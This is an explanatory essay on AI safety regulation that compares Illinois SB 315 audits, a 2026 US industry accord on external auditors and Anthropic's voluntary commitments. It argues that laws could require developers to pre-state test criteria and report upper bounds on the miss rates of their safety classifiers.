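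Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from transparency to verification. But according to Akerman, the auditors check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. The law may therefore reward vague promises, because a developer that promises only to test its classifiers regularly could hardly fail such an audit, while one that promises that catch rate will fall by no more than 2 points could.

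The US accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September 2026, gives auditors a broader task. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the external auditor should assess whether the controls are working, including those for biological and chemical threats. For a guard, that could mean measuring misses as well as checking paperwork. However, the accord creates no legal requirements, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House calls the standards due in January "minimum internal standards" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They could include a miss rate, but nothing in the announced commitments requires one.

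Companies can commit to more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, has a voluntary policy that can go beyond its framework for complying with SB 53 and similar rules. In its July 2026 summary of its commitments, Anthropic states that it regularly updates its classifiers, but the summary includes no miss rate or sample size.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists bug bounties and other red-teaming as the ways Anthropic assesses its guards against chemical and biological weapons. It also has a section on changes to these protections since the previous report. Anthropic plans to publish these reports every three to six months, so outsiders may learn of a new guard only after it has been running for some time.

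A legal limit on miss rates would be hard to write because catch rates vary so much between test sets. The limit would mean little unless the law also specified the test examples, which could then leak into training data. Lawmakers could instead require developers to state their criterion and sample size before each test and report the upper bound on the miss rate afterwards. An auditor could then check the acceptance record against what the developer had committed to.
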